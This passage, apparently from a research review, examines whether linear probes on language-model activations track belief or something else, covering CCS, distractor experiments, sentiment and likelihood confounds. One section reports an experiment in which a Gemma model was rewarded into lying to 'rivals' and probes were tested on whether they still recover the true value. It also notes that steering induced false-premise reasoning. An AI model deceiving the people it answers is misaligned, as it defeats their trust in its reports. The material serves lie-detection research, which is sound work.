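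*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares how well activations and features of the prompt predict whether a model's answer is correct. The models answered 62.2% of questions correctly in the easiest category and 19.5% in the hardest, so the question's category alone accounts for much of the predictive accuracy. Adding activations improved the prediction by about 3 points at most, which was within the variation between test splits. The paper suggests that this is because correctness depends on the world and the model doesn't have to represent it, whereas a decision to refuse must be present in the activations because the model computes it.

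Activations also sometimes clearly contain more information than a model's answers. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), linear models trained on activations with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language models did in writing, especially the less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons before answering. A variant of the method worked without any labels for the statistic in question, so it can't have learned the answer from those labels. The information was in the activations, but this doesn't make it a belief. An activation over a region's name might encode that the region is rural and poor, and a linear model could use this to estimate an unemployment rate that the language model never worked out.

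### Replacing labels with consistency

Labelled probes are limited to questions that people can answer, because people have to supply the labels. Burns and colleagues trained their probe without labels, using a method called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), so that it would also work on questions people can't answer. They argued that truth satisfies consistency rules that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy, so a search for a consistent feature should find truth.

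CCS starts from contrast pairs, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and takes the activation over the last token of each. An obvious difference between the two is the last word. To hide it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average of all "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". They then train a linear probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

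loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

Here p(yes) and p(no) are the probe's scores for the two versions. The first term measures how far the two scores are from adding up to 1, as consistent scores should. The second penalizes low confidence. Without it, the probe could give every sentence a score of 0.5 and have no loss. A probe that scores a pair at 0.9 and 0.2 has a consistency loss of (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and a confidence loss of 0.2² = 0.04, or 0.05 in total.

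A probe that gives every input the same score p has a loss of (2p − 1)² + p² = 5p² − 4p + 1. This loss is lowest at p = 0.4, where the consistency term is 0.04 and the confidence term is 0.16, for a total of 0.2. Any probe that has found something consistent should therefore have a loss below 0.2.

To answer a question, CCS averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no). The loss doesn't determine whether a high average means "yes" or "no", so Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test data and reported the better one. This means the reported accuracy can't fall below 50%. CCS averaged 71.2% over ten datasets and five models. The models' own outputs, corrected for bias toward one answer, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels averaged 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while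 the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

Even when CCS finds the right direction, its scores can at best show which answer the model favours, not its degree of belief. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the confidence term pushes every score toward 0 or 1. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while scores of 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001, however uncertain the model is.

### A zero-loss probe for any classification

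Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't favour truth. For any way of sorting questions into two groups, there is a probe with zero loss that answers "yes" to every question in one group and "no" to every question in the other.

Let h be the number of a question's group, either 0 or 1, and set p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0. The confidence term is also 0, because one of the two scores is always 0. The probe's answer is the average of p(yes) and 1 − p(no), which equals h, so it depends only on the group. The sigmoid never reaches exactly 0 or 1, but it can come arbitrarily close.

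For example, the groups could be questions with and without a digit:

| Question | Has a digit | p(yes) | p(no) | Probe's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | no | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| Are spiders mammals? | no | 0 | 1 | no | no |
| Is 2 + 2 = 4? | yes | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | yes | 1 | 0 | yes | no |

This probe is perfectly consistent and perfectly confident, and half its answers are wrong. Reversing all of them would leave half wrong too.

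A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing p(yes) and p(no) with 1 − p(yes) and 1 − p(no) for any set of questions reverses the probe's answers to them. The consistency loss stays the same because p(yes) + p(no) − 1 changes only its sign. The confidence loss also stays the same if it treats scores near 0 and near 1 alike, as it does after Farquhar and colleagues' correction to the original formula. So for any probe and any way of sorting the questions into yes and no, some probe with the same loss sorts them that way.

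The theorems cover all possible functions of the input, but a linear probe can compute only a few of these. A direction for "has a digit" would not be enough, because both versions of a question with a digit contain it, so the probe would give 1 to both, for a loss of 2. The probe needs a direction on which "Yes" scores high and "No" scores low after a question with a digit, and the reverse after a question without one. Most models may have no such direction.

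What CCS finds therefore depends on which directions the model has, how prominent they are, how the prompt is worded and how training proceeds. These factors might favour truth, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no argument that they must, so it takes experiments to find out whether they do.

### Experiments with planted distractors

Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS by adding a second feature to the text and checking which feature the probe learned. They compared it with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation in the differences between contrast pairs, and k-means, which sorts those differences into clusters. Both are standard methods that ignore consistency. They trained each method from 50 random starting points. Most of the main results come from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

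The first experiment added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. All three methods identified the sentiment of the reviews well without these words, but their accuracy fell to chance (50%) when the words were added. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the prompts by the added word instead. The results of CCS varied with the starting point, and a substantial number of its probes identified the word with 100% accuracy. Probes trained on labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained information about sentiment.

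"Banana" appears in both halves of a contrast pair, so it's not obvious how a linear probe could do this. A member of Farquhar and Varma's team explained in the discussion of a companion post that the model seems to have a direction for the combination of the two words. Activations along it are high for "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". Plots of the activations supported this, though the paper doesn't include them. The correct answer is also a combination, "positive" with a good review or "negative" with a bad one. A stronger normalisation that removed the "Banana" combination might therefore remove the correct answer too.

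The second experiment used a more natural distractor. The prompt described Alice as an expert with whom everyone agrees, then attributed to her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. All three methods learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla, but it took about five in a model trained to follow instructions. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only be detecting whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end, rather than representing what Alice thinks.

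This explanation doesn't work for the third experiment, in which Alice never gives her opinion on the text. The task was to choose the topic of a text. The examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism and avoids the word. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies but remained accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic, so CCS, which was designed to find truth, did worse here than the simpler methods.

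Harmless changes to the prompt also affected accuracy. On TruthfulQA, the methods were more accurate with Chinchilla when the prompt included an instruction to take each question literally and avoid common myths. A researcher who doesn't know the answers can't tell which prompt brings out the model's beliefs.

In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests on LLaMA 30B, CCS failed without any planted feature. The contrast pairs were plain sentences and their negations. The loss was as low as 0.003, but accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe's average score was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, so it had mostly learned to detect the negation that the normalisation was supposed to hide. Probes trained on labelled affirmative sentences also failed on negated ones.

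These experiments show that a CCS probe can find something other than belief, but not that it usually does. Few real datasets contain anything as conspicuous as "Banana", and that distractor had less effect on the instruction-tuned model. But real datasets can contain patterns that nobody has noticed, and a low loss does not rule out that the probe has found one of them.

### Many probes that work almost equally well

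Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, reran CCS on GPT-J and on UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, using datasets that the models could solve. One result supports the method. A single probe trained on all the datasets was about as accurate as separate probes for each, so CCS must be finding something the datasets share rather than a different shortcut in each.

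Roger also tried untrained probes with random weights. On some of the easier datasets, their accuracy averaged about 75%. This is partly because researchers score CCS by the better of its two readings, so a random probe that gets 25% right counts as 75% accurate. In a comment on Roger's post, Burns agreed that future work should use this baseline, but doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. He also noted that improving from 75% to 95% cuts the errors by a factor of five. Good results from random directions might even indicate that truth is prominent in the activations.

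Roger next tested whether CCS finds a unique direction by training 20 probes in sequence, each with a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy declined only slightly. For UnifiedQA, it went from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second. Burns had hoped that models would have only a few truth-like features, so that a little extra information would identify the model's beliefs among them. Roger argued that there are at least 20 candidates, and many more counting their combinations.

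Burns replied that 20 directions need not be 20 different features. For example, an activation could have 20 numbers that all equal 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Each number would then be a perfect probe, and the 20 probes would be at right angles to each other but always agree. If one number is removed, the other 19 still work as well. Removing the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which runs from the average false statement to the average true one, sets all 20 numbers to zero, so no probe can separate true statements from false ones.

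Roger had found this pattern in the real activations, where removing the direction between the two averages lowered accuracy to about 50% for both CCS and probes trained on labels. Burns took this as a sign that the models had, in effect, just one truth-like feature. That interpretation fits the questions Roger used, but the models could solve those datasets, so the datasets contain few cases where truth and belief differ. Probes that agree on questions the model gets right might still disagree on its mistakes.

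Roger's last test measured the CCS loss on new questions. It was sometimes higher than 0.2, the loss of a probe that always gives 0.4. The probes often scored "Yes" and "No" as both true or both false, but they were still accurate because they tended to give the right answer a higher score than the wrong one. Burns considered accuracy far more important than loss, and pointed out that a method that needs no labels can also train on the new questions. This is a fair defence of CCS as a way to answer questions, but scores for "Yes" and "No" that don't sum to 1 are a serious defect in a measure of degrees of belief.

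Burns also agreed with Roger that nobody knew whether the feature corresponded to the model's beliefs, and doubted that the models of the time had beliefs in any deep sense.

### Adding more rules

CCS uses only one rule of probability, and *Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision"*, by Hänni, Laurito and colleagues, proposes adding others. For any claims P and Q, exactly one of "P and Q", "P and not Q", "Q and not P" and "neither P nor Q" is true, so their scores should add up to 1. The score for P should equal the sum of the first two. Giving every sentence a score of 0.5 would break the first rule, because the four scores would add up to 2. That rule could therefore replace the confidence term and leave room for a degree of belief such as 0.6. The paper also suggests requiring scores to follow Bayes' rule and to stay the same when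 the question is reworded in the prompt.

Hänni (2023), in *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape*, took the idea to its limit by requiring all the scores to come from a single probability function. But everyday language doesn't clearly separate "P and Q", "Q, supposing P" and "P implies Q", so a rule about one of them may test another. Burns liked the proposal for more rules but worried that the models of the time handled "and" and "or" too poorly for a linear probe to read the result.

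These rules would eliminate some of the false discoveries. If the same question appears once with "Banana" and once with "Shed", a probe that depends on the word will give it two different scores and break the rule about prompts. To follow the rules, the digit probe would have to give suitable scores to combinations such as "cats are mammals and 2 + 2 = 4", and there is no reason to expect the model to encode those.

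But some useless probes would still pass a test of logical consistency. A probe could give 0.5 to every simple claim and 0.25 to every pair of simple claims joined by "and". A coherent person would assign the same probabilities to independent coin tosses, and they contain no information about whether a claim about cats or mammals is true.

Levinstein and Herrmann show that consistency doesn't rule out rival concepts either. The probability that a claim is true and commonly believed and the probability that it's false or not commonly believed always add up to 1, so a probe that gave these two numbers to the two halves of a contrast pair would satisfy CCS. However, it would have to apply a different concept to each half. If it applied "true and commonly believed" to both, a little-known truth and its negation would each get 0, for a loss of 1. "Believed by most people" is a stronger rival because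 a probe can apply it to both halves and still be consistent, as long as most people have an opinion on the question.

The hardest alternative to rule out is that a probe tracks the opinion of some other coherent thinker. Someone who believes that spiders are mammals can still apply "and", "or" and Bayes' rule correctly, and give the same answer however the question is worded. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent many such viewpoints, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe makes it easier to predict internet text. Their direct evidence is limited. They also tried to show that CCS picks up the mistaken beliefs of political groups, but got only inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They still thought the idea was probably right, and suspected that the model was too weak or that their code had a bug.

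A search for perfect coherence could also miss the model's own beliefs. If they are somewhat incoherent, the search may select a more coherent feature instead. Farquhar and colleagues think even very capable systems are likely to have somewhat incoherent beliefs, because both exact Bayesian reasoning and approximations to it take enormous amounts of computation.

More promising tests would look for differences between the model's own beliefs and those it attributes to others. Hänni and colleagues suggested training probes on labels for what a particular speaker, such as North Korean state media, would call true, and comparing their directions with the one CCS finds. In a talk about the Alice experiments, Varma (2024) proposed studying the model's internal mechanisms to see whether it represents truth with a different structure from other features. Farquhar and colleagues wrote that evidence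 of a structural difference between a model's own knowledge and simulated knowledge would substantially change their minds about methods like CCS.

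## Sentiment, likelihood and other concepts a probe may pick up

A probe trained on truth labels can pick up any property that correlates with truth in its training statements. Sentiment is a likely one, because language models represent it clearly and because people use words such as "right" and "wrong" for values as well as facts. To tell whether a probe measures sentiment or belief, researchers need to test it on negative statements that the model believes and positive statements that it doesn't. They need similar tests for the likelihood of a text, common opinion and surface cues such as length.

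### Three meanings of sentiment

Researchers use "sentiment" to mean at least three things. The first is tone, or how positive or negative the wording is. "Happily, the clinic closed" and "Sadly, the clinic closed" report the same event in different tones. Tone would correlate with truth labels if, for example, a dataset took its true statements from an encyclopedia and its false ones from alarmed social media posts.

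A statement's pleasantness depends on what it describes. "The 1918 influenza killed millions of people" is neutral in tone but describes something terrible. If most false statements in a medical dataset describe safe treatments as dangerous, pleasantness will predict the labels.

Approval and assent are both favourable verdicts, but a model approves of a policy, such as legal abortion, and assents to a factual claim, such as "'a' comes before 'b'", by answering "right". A model can assent to "Slavery was legal in Virginia in 1850" and still disapprove of slavery. If a model is mostly right, its assent will mostly match the truth labels. Assent is also close to belief, so a probe that tracks it may be measuring belief, or may only be predicting what the model is about to answer.

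A method that sorts film reviews by tone can answer "Is this review positive?" correctly every time without any general notion of truth, because the correct answer is "yes" exactly when the review is positive. Contrast pairs help a little by showing each review with both answers, so its tone alone doesn't determine whether the completed answer is true. But the final yes-or-no answers still match the tone of the reviews. When the word "Banana" ruined the accuracy of CCS on film reviews, CCS was no longer sorting them by tone, so the experiment is weaker evidence about whether it could find truth elsewhere.

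### A direction for tone

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They generated short film reviews from a template, using positive or negative adjectives and verbs, and applied five methods to find a direction that separated the positive adjectives from the negative ones. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. A random direction scored about 0.02 or less against the others.

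The direction also responds to negation. In "You never fail", the activation over "fail" starts negative and becomes positive in later layers. This happened between the first and tenth layers in 78% to 100% of 27 such examples, depending on the method.

Removing the sentiment direction reduced the model's above-chance accuracy on real film reviews by 76%. Nearly half of that loss came from the activations over commas, which summarized the sentiment of the preceding words. Marks and Tegmark trained their truth probes on the activations over the full stop for a similar reason, and noted the resemblance. A truth probe's input may therefore encode the sentence's tone as well as its truth value.

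However, one direction may not hold everything a model represents about tone. Tigges and colleagues could reverse every prediction on their template reviews by swapping the activation along their best direction, but the same swap reversed only 53.5% of predictions on real reviews. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived a direction from paraphrases of nine short emotional stories, without using any reviews. In Qwen3-4B, it separated positive from negative film-review sentences with an AUROC of 0.832, nearly matching a classifier trained on 5,000 labelled examples (0.837). But a different language model, RoBERTa, reached 0.912 without training on labelled reviews, so the single direction missed some of the information about tone.

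### The Valence-Assent Axis

The most direct evidence that sentiment and truth overlap comes from Lu, Song and Wang's *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025). They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for its opinion on 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option". In one format, the model answered A for support or B for opposition, and in the other it rated its support from 0 to 9. They used principal component analysis to find the direction along which activations at the last token of the prompt varied most.

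The directions from the two formats were most alike at layer 28 of 48, with a correlation of 0.761. At that layer, the direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation in the activations, and scores along it correlated with the model's choices at 0.892. No other component had a correlation above 0.3.

Lu and colleagues steered the model by adding multiples of this judgement axis to its activations, to see what else the axis affected. Steering toward support made the model rate news headlines as more positive. It also made the model prefer the positive word in pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", with a slope of 0.795 on their scale. For neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana", the slope was 0.03, not distinguishable from zero.

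Lu and colleagues compared the judgement axis with two others, which they found in the same way from different tasks. To find the valence axis, they had the model classify words such as "gain" and "loss" as positive or negative. To find the truth axis, they had it answer "right" or "wrong" to claims about alphabetical order. Scores along the judgement axis correlated at 0.964 with scores along the valence axis and at 0.995 with scores along the truth axis. The correlation was 0.988 with a truth axis found from simple sums. They therefore renamed the judgement axis the Valence-Assent Axis and concluded that the model represents "what is good" and "what is true" on a shared dimension.

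Steering also changed the model's reasoning. When steered toward a false answer, the model often wrote a consistent argument with a false premise. For example, it justified the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet by saying that "i" comes before "h". On factual questions, all eight models tested, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, produced more of these arguments as steering toward the wrong answer became stronger.

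### Similar scores don't require the same direction

Correlations of 0.964 and 0.995 between scores can arise even if the axes point in quite different directions. Suppose activations are pairs of numbers, clustered around (2, 2) for "right" and (−2, −2) for "wrong", with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each number. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but scores along both are near 2 in the "right" cluster and near −2 in the "wrong" cluster. If the clusters are equally large, the correlation between the two scores is 4 / (4 + 0.25) = 0.94. The task about alphabetical order has this form because the model gives one of two answers.

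Lu and colleagues also compared the directions themselves, which are related but too different to call a single axis. In Qwen2.5-14B, the judgement axis had a correlation of 0.556 with the valence axis and 0.640 with the truth axis. A correlation of 0.640 corresponds to an angle of roughly 50 degrees, which is still a substantial overlap because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a correlation near 0. Across the eight models, the judgement axis's correlation ranged from 0.327 to 0.684 with valence and from 0.382 to 0.804 with truth.

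A more serious problem is that every task required a verdict. The activations came from the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered "support", "positive" or "right". The axis may therefore encode whether the model is about to give a favourable answer, rather than how good or true the statement is. The result for neutral words shows that the axis doesn't control every choice between two words, but it doesn't rule out this explanation, because "correct" and "incorrect" are themselves verdicts. Lu and colleagues also expect the axis to matter little when no stance is required, as in "3 + 8 = ?".

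In seven of the eight models, scores along the judgement axis predicted the model's own answers better than the correct ones. Gemma-2-9B, for example, got 51% of the alphabetical-order questions right, and its scores predicted its own answers with an AUROC of 1.000 and the correct answers with an AUROC of 0.706. The exception was the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, with an AUROC of 0.938 for its own answers and 0.999 for the correct ones.

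Scores that follow the model rather than the labels are a good sign in a measure of belief. But the experiments don't show that pleasant facts get higher truth scores than unpleasant ones, because claims about letters and sums are neither. They also don't cover the usual truth probe, which reads a plain statement with no request for a verdict.

### Value entanglement and the "value axis"

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, varied moral and grammatical value independently. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, and gave each one four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but the correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. Qwen rated the grammar of two error-free sentences on a scale from −10 to 10, giving −3.77 to one about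 abandoning one's children and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water projects.

Prices showed a similar effect. Cho and colleagues placed objects such as watches in the background of the same moral and immoral scenes and asked models to rate their economic value. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the scene, much more strongly than with the real price. Newer closed models, such as GPT-5.4 nano, also showed the effect on prices but rated grammar accurately. Further checks suggested that pleasantness, text rarity and brand familiarity did not explain the effect.

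Interventions showed that the overlap affects behaviour. When Cho and colleagues reversed the activations along a direction for moral value, the correlation between Qwen's economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. They used reversal, a stronger intervention, because simply removing the direction had not worked reliably. The influence went mostly one way, as neither grammar nor price had much effect on moral ratings. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between morality and price scores also changed with depth, from 0.37 in an early layer to −0.80 in a middle layer.

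This makes it more plausible that moral value could also affect judgements about truth, but truth was not among the attributes tested. Probes at different layers could even have opposite biases.

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) use "value" differently, to mean how likely the model's current approach is to succeed. They computed their direction from 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1. They took the first paragraph written after the player discovered the rule and subtracted the average activation before the point where the paragraph satisfies the rule from the average activation after that point.

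They then had Qwen3-8B solve competition mathematics problems and asked it whether its answer was correct. Scores along the axis were higher for "yes" than for "no". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, the order reversed, so the axis doesn't simply respond to the word "yes". The Valence-Assent experiments needed this kind of control. Steering toward high value also made the model less likely to backtrack and more likely to say that its partial solution would turn out to be right.

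But confidence of success differs from belief in a statement, since a model asked to write a convincing lie may be confident of success while it writes something it represents as false. The axis also responds to things other than correctness. Jiang and colleagues found lower scores for programs whose variable names they had replaced with single letters, which shouldn't stop a program from working. The axis distinguished these programs from the originals better than it distinguished programs with logical bugs. After they trained models to choose a particular word from a list, that word scored highest in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%.

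A probe trained on a model's own right and wrong answers could easily find a direction that tracks the model's confidence of success rather than its belief in the answer, because the two usually rise together when the model is trying to answer correctly.

### A two-by-two test

A direct test for sentiment uses all four combinations of truth and pleasantness. For example:

- true and pleasant: "Vaccination wiped out smallpox"
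- true and unpleasant: "The 1918 influenza killed millions of people"
- false and pleasant: "Doctors have wiped out malaria everywhere"
- false and unpleasant: "Chickenpox kills most people who catch it"

Suppose a probe gives these groups the following average scores, which are invented for illustration:

| | Pleasant | Unpleasant | Effect of pleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
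| False | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Effect of truth | 0.35 | 0.45 | |

The average truth effect is 0.40 (from 0.35 and 0.45) and the average sentiment effect is 0.35 (from 0.30 and 0.40), so the probe responds almost as strongly to pleasantness as to truth.

Suppose that a dataset contains only true pleasant statements and false unpleasant ones, and that every statement gets its group's average score. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe is 100% accurate. The gap between the groups is 0.75, the sum of the two effects (0.40 + 0.35). A dataset with only true unpleasant statements and false pleasant ones would have a gap of 0.05, the difference between the two effects (0.40 − 0.35).

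Even accuracy on all four groups can hide the problem. With equal groups and a cut-off of 0.5, the probe is 75% accurate because it labels the false pleasant statements as true. Moving the cut-off to 0.58 makes it 100% accurate again, but unpleasant true statements still score 0.30 lower than pleasant ones. Researchers therefore need to report each group's average score as well as the accuracy.

Pleasantness has a slightly larger effect on the probe's raw sums for false statements (1.94) than for true ones (1.79). The difference is proportionally larger after the sigmoid (0.40 versus 0.30), mostly because the sigmoid compresses differences near 0 and 1.

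A model's degree of belief might really be higher for good news, in which case even a perfect belief probe would show a sentiment effect. The test for sentiment is therefore clearest on facts the model has certainly learned, where its degree of belief should be near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. Researchers can then change the tone separately from the truth, for instance by adding "happily" or "sadly" to the same statement.

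### When the training data leave two groups empty

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, tested what happens when two labels agree throughout a probe's training data, which he calls perfect aliasing. He gave models a secret number, 0 or 1, that they were supposed to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true number and the expected answer are the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations could have learned either one.

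One version of Gemma-2-9B learned through rewards to lie to every rival. In its conversations with rivals, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true number and 0.994 for the expected answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 for the true number, so the activations still contained that information. Some of the gain may have come from having about twice as many training examples, and the probe may have been reading a copy of the number from the prompt.

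Testing on more conversations with allies wouldn't have revealed the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu found two probes that were both 100% accurate on new conversations with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Similarly, a truth probe trained only on pleasant truths and unpleasant falsehoods could be tracking either truth or pleasantness. The natural remedy is to add unpleasant truths and pleasant falsehoods to its training data.

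### Separating assent from correctness

The same design can separate whether an answer is correct from whether the model judges it correct. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answer mathematics problems and questions about film actors. Lu kept one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, asked the model whether it believed each was correct, and kept only confident verdicts. The most informative cases were wrong answers that the model accepted and correct answers that it rejected.

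Unlike in the 2025 experiments, Lu took the activations from the end of the answer, before asking the model for a verdict. He computed one direction for correctness, holding the verdict constant, and one for the verdict, holding correctness constant. He fitted both on one subject and tested them on the other.

The verdict direction ranked accepted answers above rejected ones in all eight tests, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction did worse than chance at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with AUROCs from 0.167 to 0.441. Even a mass-mean probe trained only on correctness labels ranked wrong answers that the model accepted above correct answers that it rejected, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

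This is fairly good evidence that such probes measure belief, because it in effect tests them on the model's mistakes, and they followed the model. The result also held on TruthfulQA and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. But Lu points out that the verdict might depend on how familiar or fluent an answer is, or reflect the model's commitment to what it has said. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a truth probe on the first turn of a conversation with Qwen2.5-7B and then left it unchanged. After the user spoke again, the probe's output moved with the answer the model kept, which would happen whether the probe measured belief or commitment.

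The sample is also limited to questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, with confident verdicts on both answers. The results therefore don't show how often a probe would follow the verdict in ordinary use.

### Removing sentiment and retraining

Another approach is to delete the sentiment direction from the activations. If s is that direction, scaled to length 1, the altered activation is

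x′ = x − (x·s)s

This subtracts the part of x that lies along s. For x = (3, 4) and s = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Researchers can then apply the original truth probe to the altered activations, or train a new probe on them.

If the original probe gets much worse after a component is removed, it depended on that component. If a new probe trained after the removal does well, the activations still separate true from false statements without the component, but the original probe may still have used it. When two directions have a cosine similarity of c, removing one leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the other's length. For c = 0.64, about the similarity between the judgement and truth axes in Qwen2.5-14B, that fraction is 0.77, so a new probe could still use most of the truth direction after the judgement axis was removed.

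If the new probe fails, either the old one was reading sentiment or removing the sentiment direction also removed information about truth. When every true statement in the data is pleasant and every false one is unpleasant, the direction from the average unpleasant statement to the average pleasant one is also the direction from the average false statement to the average true one. Removing it would leave a new truth probe near chance on those statements, as in Roger's experiment. Researchers can avoid this by estimating the sentiment direction from data in which truth and pleasantness are independent, or from text that is neither true nor false, such as exclamations.

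A truth probe's success after the removal can also be misleading, because some sentiment information may remain in other directions, and a probe trained on the altered activations could rely on it. Researchers should therefore also train a new sentiment probe on those activations. If it can still detect sentiment, the truth probe may be relying on sentiment too.

Finally, any removal disturbs the model a little, so its effect should be compared with that of random removals of the same size. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, made this comparison in two small Qwen2.5 models. They computed eight emotion directions, and scores along these alone classified tweets as positive or negative with 88.7% and 90.7% accuracy. But removing the directions reduced the models' own accuracy on tweets by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than random removals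 did. On film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and were not statistically significant.

So a probe can find plenty of sentiment in directions the model barely uses. These experiments concern sentiment classification, though. To test a truth probe, researchers would remove sentiment, train a new probe and test it with the two-by-two design. If the new probe's sentiment effect falls from 0.35 to near 0 while its truth effect stays near 0.40, it can tell true from false without relying on sentiment.

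### Likelihood

True statements are often more likely as text than false ones. After "The city of Paris is in", a model gives "France" a much higher probability than "Japan", so a probe could match the labels by detecting whether the last word was expected.

To check whether a probe might be tracking likelihood instead of truth, Marks and Tegmark first measured how closely the truth of their statements correlated with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave them. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for translations of Spanish words, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although this makes the sentence false. A probe that tracks likelihood should therefore get most negated statements wrong.

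They also trained probes on text that makes no factual claims and ends in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely one. These probes worked well on some datasets, such as the Spanish translations, where likelihood and truth nearly coincide. They did worse than chance on others, especially those where likelihood and truth are negatively correlated. Probes trained on truth labels did much better overall, so the models must represent something about truth beyond the likelihood of the last token.

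The results from steering were less clear. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along each direction and measured how far the model's verdicts on false statements moved toward its verdicts on true ones. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, a mass-mean direction from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, and the best truth direction, from statements about cities and their negations, scored 0.85. Shifting true statements toward false gave scores of 0.54 and 0.97, respectively.

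The likelihood direction may have done so well because the steering test used only affirmative Spanish translations, where likelihood and truth had a correlation of 0.95. A test on negated translations would be more informative, since steering toward "likely" should then move the model's verdict away from "true".

The control also covers only one kind of likelihood, how expected the last token is. A statement can be unlikely because it uses rare words or an awkward construction, even if its ending is predictable. Researchers can test for this by comparing a common and a rare wording of the same claim, which a belief probe should score the same. Alternatively, they can subtract the part of each score that log-probability predicts, as Lu did for log-probability and length together. After Lu's subtraction, the verdict direction still did better than the correctness direction in all eight tests.

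However, statistically controlling for everything that correlates with likelihood would also remove some of the belief. A model gives "France" a high probability after "Paris is in" because it has learned where Paris is. Negations and paraphrases are better tests because they change the likelihood of the text while the model's knowledge of the fact stays the same.

### Common opinion

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data can't separate truth from "commonly believed", because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements. Testing a probe on the model's unusual mistakes, or on common misconceptions that the model rejects, can separate belief from common opinion. For example, many people think the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If a model consistently denies this, a belief probe should give the claim a low score and a probe for common opinion should give it a high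 one.

The comparison also needs obscure facts. Few people have an opinion on whether Ouagadougou lies west of Niamey, but a model may know that it does. If so, a belief probe should score this claim well above the one about the Great Wall, and a probe for common opinion should do the reverse. As with sentiment, the four group averages are enough to calculate the effects of both belief and popularity.

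*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* offers some evidence that models represent truth and popular belief differently. It trained a probe to separate falsehoods that people in a historical period believed from falsehoods that they didn't. This probe's direction was nearly at right angles to the truth probe's, so the truth probe was not simply detecting what people once believed. It is harder to rule out that the truth probe detects present-day opinion, which agrees with the truth labels much more often than past opinion does.

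### Length, word frequency and other surface cues

Some probes may respond only to particular words. In LLaMA-2-7B, the smallest model that Marks and Tegmark studied, statements comparing two numbers clustered by features such as whether they contained "eighty", not by whether they were true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth probes in early layers mostly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negated.

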